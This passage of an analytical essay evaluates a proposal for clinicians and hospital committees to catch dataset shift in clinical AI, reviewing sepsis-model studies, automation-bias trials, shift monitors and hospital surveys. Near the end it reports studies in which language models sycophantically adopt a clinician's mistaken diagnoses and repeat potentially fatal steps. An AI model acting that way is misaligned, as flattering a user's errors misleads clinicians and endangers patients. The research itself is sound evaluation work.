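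The alert counts don't show whether the model performed worse, because Wong and colleagues did not check which patients had sepsis. Someone would have to review the cases behind the alerts, separately for patients with and without Covid-19. Under the letter's definition, dataset shift requires the model to perform worse, and neither publication measured whether it did. The letter nevertheless describes dataset shift as the cause. Singh also co-wrote the alert study, which was published four months later and said only that dataset shift "could have" been the cause.

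Many of the alerts may have correctly identified people in danger, since more than a quarter of the patients in hospital with Covid-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Turning off the alerts may still have been right, because hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection and nurses had little time to spare. The shutdown was temporary, although the letter uses the word "decommission". Michigan was using the original model for alerts again before it moved to Epic's second version, which it was running by November 2024.

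### Epic's sepsis model since then

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools. Three of these tested the sepsis model, and their pooled AUC was 0.65, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The three studies covered 11 sites, but the sites were not fully independent, because two of the studies took place at Michigan and the third covered nine hospitals in one network. Across those nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan IHPI, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

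Dataset shift probably explains only part of the gap between Epic's figures and everyone else's. Patel and colleagues suggest several causes, including overfitting, different patients, changes over time and different alert thresholds. Thresholds can't be the reason because, as Patel and colleagues point out, the AUC doesn't depend on them. The definition of sepsis may matter more. In their 2026 study of the model's second version, Wong and colleagues note that comparing the original with "nonclinical outcome labels" may have contributed to the discrepancy.

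Studies also differ in how they score a model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the original model. Kamran and colleagues found an AUC of 0.47 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians acted, so differences between hospitals don't explain the whole range.

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson objected that the review covers mostly first-generation models. This is true of all three sepsis studies. The spokesperson also pointed to Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of the second version, which had an AUC of at least 0.82 in every health system. On the same patients, the original had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84.

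The newer model is clearly better, but most of its alarms are still false. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alarms or miss far more cases. All four health systems tuned the model locally, and the results may not hold for a hospital that doesn't. Dutta and colleagues, who also trained the model locally, found no decline over nearly six months in 2024, but that period was short and included no disruption like that of spring 2020.

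### Does overreliance count as dataset shift?

The last question on the letter's checklist is whether the AI system has changed how people use it. The example is software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Early studies suggested that the software helped radiologists, but some later ones found that radiologists did worse with it. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the worse performance to overreliance.

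Overreliance is a danger, but calling it dataset shift stretches the term. The mammograms are the same and the software reads them as well as before, so it is the radiologist who has changed. The letter's definition requires a mismatch in the data. A hospital committee has to deal with the problem whatever it's called, but the name can lead it to the wrong remedy. Recalibrating or retraining the model, as the checklist suggests, wouldn't make a radiologist look more carefully.

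Sepsis alerts would have been a better example, because they can change the data. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which Wong and colleagues' 2026 definition of sepsis requires, so the alert can help create a recorded case that then counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because recorded sepsis stayed at about its earlier rate when the second version was introduced and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first. But if the first version's alerts had already changed what doctors ordered, the earlier rate would include the effect.

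## What remedies have Kohane and his co-authors proposed, and do they work?

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* divides the work of catching dataset shift between clinicians and an AI governance committee, the hospital group that approves clinical models and can switch them off. Clinicians should notice when a prediction clashes with their own judgment, and ask themselves whether their own practice is unusual or has recently changed. The committee should make it easy to report a concern, tell whoever reported it what happened next, and monitor the models itself. The checklist gives both groups tasks for each kind of change, including these:

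| Change | Clinicians | Committee | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New record software | Report models that start to behave differently | Check that each input still comes from the right field | Correct the fields, retrain, or both |
| A new kind of clinic | Report outputs that seem less sensible there | Run a silent trial first | Retrain or tune on local patients |
| A new treatment | Report risks that are regularly too high or too low | Track accuracy and calibration | Retrain on patients treated since the change |
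| A disease becomes more or less common | Report the same for particular groups of patients | Track the mix of diagnoses as well | Recalibrate, and retrain if necessary |
| An unexpected event, such as a pandemic | Report models it may affect | Monitor performance and keep a channel open for reports | Switch off for a time, or retrain |

In a silent trial, the hospital runs a model on its current patients without showing clinicians the output, then compares the predictions with what happened. Recalibration adjusts the model's predicted risks, while retraining fits the model again on newer data.

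The letter's only evidence that this arrangement works is the Michigan shutdown, which followed complaints from nurses. Other studies have tested parts of the arrangement separately.

### Do clinicians notice a faulty model?

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a randomised study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in JAMA in 2023. The team asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to decide whether patients in real cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray it had relied on.

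The team also built deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The heatmaps did not help, even when they highlighted something irrelevant such as low bone density.

Doctors with training in AI can be misled too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in ChatGPT's advice on three cases. This group's diagnostic score was 14 points lower than the other group's after adjustment. Since the score covers all six cases, the drop on the three with errors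 was probably about twice as large. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because all the physicians had taken it.

A mammography study comes closer to dataset shift, because the system seemed reliable before it began to make mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings supposedly suggested by an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

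In all three studies, the researchers invented the errors and included them far more often than a good product would make them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomised crossover trial in which the errors were the model's own. The model displayed a wrong diagnosis in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the error in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so most of the matches may not reflect blind trust. Only 12 readings went from right to wrong because of the model's errors, while 477 went from wrong to right with its help.

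The model therefore did far more good than harm, but the result is a problem for the letter's proposal. On most of the readings where the pathologist accepted the model's mistake, the pathologist had no correct judgment for the model to contradict.

None of these experiments asked clinicians to report a fault. Reporting is easier in one respect than rejecting a wrong prediction on the spot, because a nurse can notice over several weeks that there are too many alerts, as happened at Michigan. But other faults are almost impossible to see from the bedside. If a model gives a 20% risk of death to patients whose true risk is 10%, a doctor who has treated 20 of them would expect four deaths and see about two. Even if the model were right, chance would produce two or fewer deaths about one time in five. Detecting the error requires counting outcomes across the whole hospital, which is why the letter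 assigns calibration to the committee.

### Can a hospital detect a shift and correct it?

Outcomes arrive late, so a hospital that waits for them may keep using a failing model for weeks. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor that doesn't need outcomes. The team used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. Their model predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data up to 2018, then replayed the later records as if the model were in use.

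The monitor compares the model's outputs for a recent group of patients with its outputs for an earlier group, and signals a shift if the two differ by more than chance would explain. When the researchers applied it to successive 14-day periods, it signalled a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. It did not detect the pandemic when they compared the whole period at once. It also found a shift when they moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, but not in the other direction.

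At one hospital, the monitor detected changes in how many BNP and D-dimer tests (blood tests for heart failure and clots) doctors ordered. Among patients with respiratory disease, the model's AUC was 0.12 lower after these changes. This supports the warning in Kohane's earlier work that a change in doctors' ordering can harm a model. But two hospitals adopted a high-sensitivity troponin test in 2015 without causing a detectable shift, although the letter's checklist uses that test as an example. A change on the checklist is a reason to examine a model, but doesn't mean the model has got worse.

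This kind of monitor can't detect pure concept shift, because a model's outputs depend only on its inputs. It also can't distinguish a harmful shift from a harmless one, and Subasri and colleagues needed the outcomes to do that.

They also found that retraining the model when the monitor signalled a shift worked better than retraining it at fixed intervals or not retraining it, but how much better is unclear. The paper reports an AUC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. Even if the retrained model had scored a perfect 1.0, the unchanged one would have scored only 0.56, barely better than guessing. The paper's gains from training across hospitals are around 0.04 or 0.05, so 0.44 may be a misprint.

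Retraining can also make a model worse. Longer training periods made the model overfit and lose what it had learned earlier, and the more the researchers tuned a model on community hospitals' patients, the worse it performed at academic hospitals. Subasri and colleagues say that other hospitals would have to find their own settings for the monitor and the updates. They note that regulators haven't clearly defined which parts of a continually updated model may change after approval.

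### How many hospitals check their models?

The American Hospital Association surveyed hospitals about their AI between April and September 2024. According to ONC, the federal office for health information technology, 71% used predictive AI built into their record software. Of these, 82% had evaluated models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after deployment. Two-thirds said a dedicated committee or task force was among those responsible for evaluation.

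These figures include hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey but counted only hospitals that checked most or all of their models. They also included hospitals whose models were separate from the record software. By this stricter standard, 53% monitored their models after deployment, and 33% did none of the three checks.

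By 2024 the committees proposed in the letter were common, but thorough monitoring was much less so. The true figures may be lower, since only about half of the hospitals responded and those that did were reporting on themselves. The survey also doesn't show whether monitoring ever led a hospital to fix a model or switch it off. Many hospitals may be unable to retrain a model themselves, because 80% of those with predictive AI used models from their records vendor.

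### Changing the model itself

The letter also recommends "shift-stable" algorithms, which two of its authors, Subbaswamy and Saria, had discussed in a 2020 paper. Developers decide which relationships in the data are likely to change, then build a model that doesn't depend on them. For example, they might expect the link between the hour of a blood test and the patient's condition to vary between hospitals, and stop the model from using it.

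This stability can reduce accuracy. When the ward in the earlier example moved its routine blood draws to 4 am, a model that ignored the hour would have been unaffected. But the hour was the original model's only input. Without it, the model would give every patient the average risk of 3.8%, which is well calibrated but useless for deciding whom to see first. A real model would have other inputs, and its accuracy would depend on how well they made up for losing the hour.

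Finlayson and colleagues say that shift-stable algorithms can "often" correct for biases that come from practice patterns. The evidence for related methods is less encouraging. For example, domain generalisation tries to learn relationships that hold across several settings. Subasri and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it showed promise on medical images but had limited effectiveness on health records. This may be because much of the useful information in a health record comes from local practice.

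Four years after the letter, Li and colleagues, a different group that also included Kohane, proposed almost the opposite: making general-purpose models respond to their setting. They are mainly concerned with contextual errors, where an output fits the medical record but is wrong for the patient because context is missing or misinterpreted. In one example, a patient who never followed up on a referral to a cancer specialist comes to the emergency department with severe symptoms. A reminder to book the appointment would fit the record but might not help if the patient lives far from the clinic or has no childcare.

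Li and colleagues argue that the usual ways of adapting a model can't cover every combination of disease, population and clinic:

- Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of a particular task, needs carefully prepared data. Such data are scarce for rare diseases and some groups of patients, and the extra training can make a model worse at other tasks. Privacy rules may also stop hospitals from passing a model around so that each can train it on its own patients.
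- Prompting depends on the skill of the person who writes the instructions, and a doctor in an emergency has little time to refine them. It also can't reliably deal with changes in how medicine defines a disease.
- Retrieval, in which the model looks up documents before answering, works only if somebody has collected documents that suit the patient.

Their alternative is "context-switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning while in use, without retraining. The same model might rely on other data when a scan is missing, apply local guidelines in another country, or explain a result differently to a specialist than to a patient. They suggest several ways to build this, such as a system that passes each part of a case to a specialised model, or training that rewards each clinically relevant reasoning step.

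The paper proposes context-switching but contains no experiment. There is some evidence for the problem it describes. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, reports that when researchers changed medical exam questions so that the right answer became "none of the other answers", leading models' accuracy fell, in some cases by more than a third. Handler also notes that newer models have replaced many of those tested. Even for the tested models, the result doesn't show that context-switching would help.

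The cancer referral example also shows a limit to the idea. However well a model adapts, it can't take the patient's lack of childcare into account if nobody has recorded it, so it would have to ask the patient. Li and colleagues suggest giving this patient a chatbot that monitors symptoms at home and keeps the medical team informed. That may be useful, but the patient would still have to get to the specialist.

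Context-switching would also make the committee's job harder. A silent trial shows how a model behaves with the patients and staff present at the time, so a model designed to behave differently elsewhere would need more testing. Li and colleagues accept that evaluation would have to change and call for new benchmarks that vary the context.

### Does the clinician's check work for language models?

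The letter treats disagreement between doctor and model as a warning sign. A doctor using a language model often describes the case and may mention a suspected diagnosis, which can influence the answer. Li and colleagues themselves warn that language models tend to be sycophantic, going along with what the user seems to believe.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft measured this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), using 61 diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 variants of eight models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone, then received the same case with an expert's list of diagnoses and an instruction to do its own analysis. The share of answers that included at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share that included none fell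 from 2.8% to 0.1%.

A doctor who shares a list therefore learns little when the model agrees with it. But these lists included the correct diagnosis, so much of the agreement was desirable. After seeing them, the models named the correct diagnosis 20 percentage points more often. Cases in which the doctor is wrong would test the warning sign better.

Lopez and colleagues tested this with lists that left out the correct diagnosis. On average, the models named the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than they had on their own. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, but Gemini 3 Pro showed no drop at its high reasoning setting. Most models could still point a mistaken doctor towards the right diagnosis in most cases, though less reliably than if the doctor had suggested no diagnoses.

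The misleading input also included harmful next steps. On average, the models repeated 32% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times, and the figure fell to 5% when they counted only steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped in the three models they tried it on.

A simpler precaution is for doctors to get the model's assessment before entering their own. This won't be enough if the model also reads the patient's record, because notes and test orders can reveal what the doctor suspects, as they did with the predictive models in Kohane's earlier research.

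Even when doctors disagree with the model, they may defer to it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

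These numbers are small, and the study wasn't randomised. Some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, sources are meant to help doctors catch wrong answers, and here physicians usually accepted a wrong answer when they thought a source supported it.

### Tools outside the hospital's control

The letter's plan depends on the hospital knowing which models its doctors use. In December 2025 Kohane gave a lecture at Mount Sinai, a New York health system. According to Mount Sinai's report of the event, he said that many doctors already use AI tools "without visibility or oversight by health care systems", and he named OpenEvidence, an AI search engine for clinicians. Handler likewise writes that doctors often bypass their IT departments to use AI. If a doctor uses such a tool independently, the committee can't run a silent trial first,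 monitor the tool's answers or switch it off.

According to Mount Sinai's report, Kohane also said that health systems should give clinicians AI support where they need it now, without first spending several years discussing governance. This can be consistent with the 2021 letter, in which he and his co-authors asked committees to test and monitor models, because his complaint is about how long institutions talk before adopting any. A hospital could follow both recommendations by quickly starting a silent trial of a tool its doctors want, which might also give them less reason to find their own tools.

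But faster adoption would make monitoring more important, and hospitals were already adopting language models without much of it. Everson and colleagues found that 28% of the hospitals that did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models already had a language model in their record software in 2024. Language models are also harder to check, because a summary or a piece of advice may have no recorded outcome to score it against, whereas a sepsis prediction eventually turns out right or wrong.
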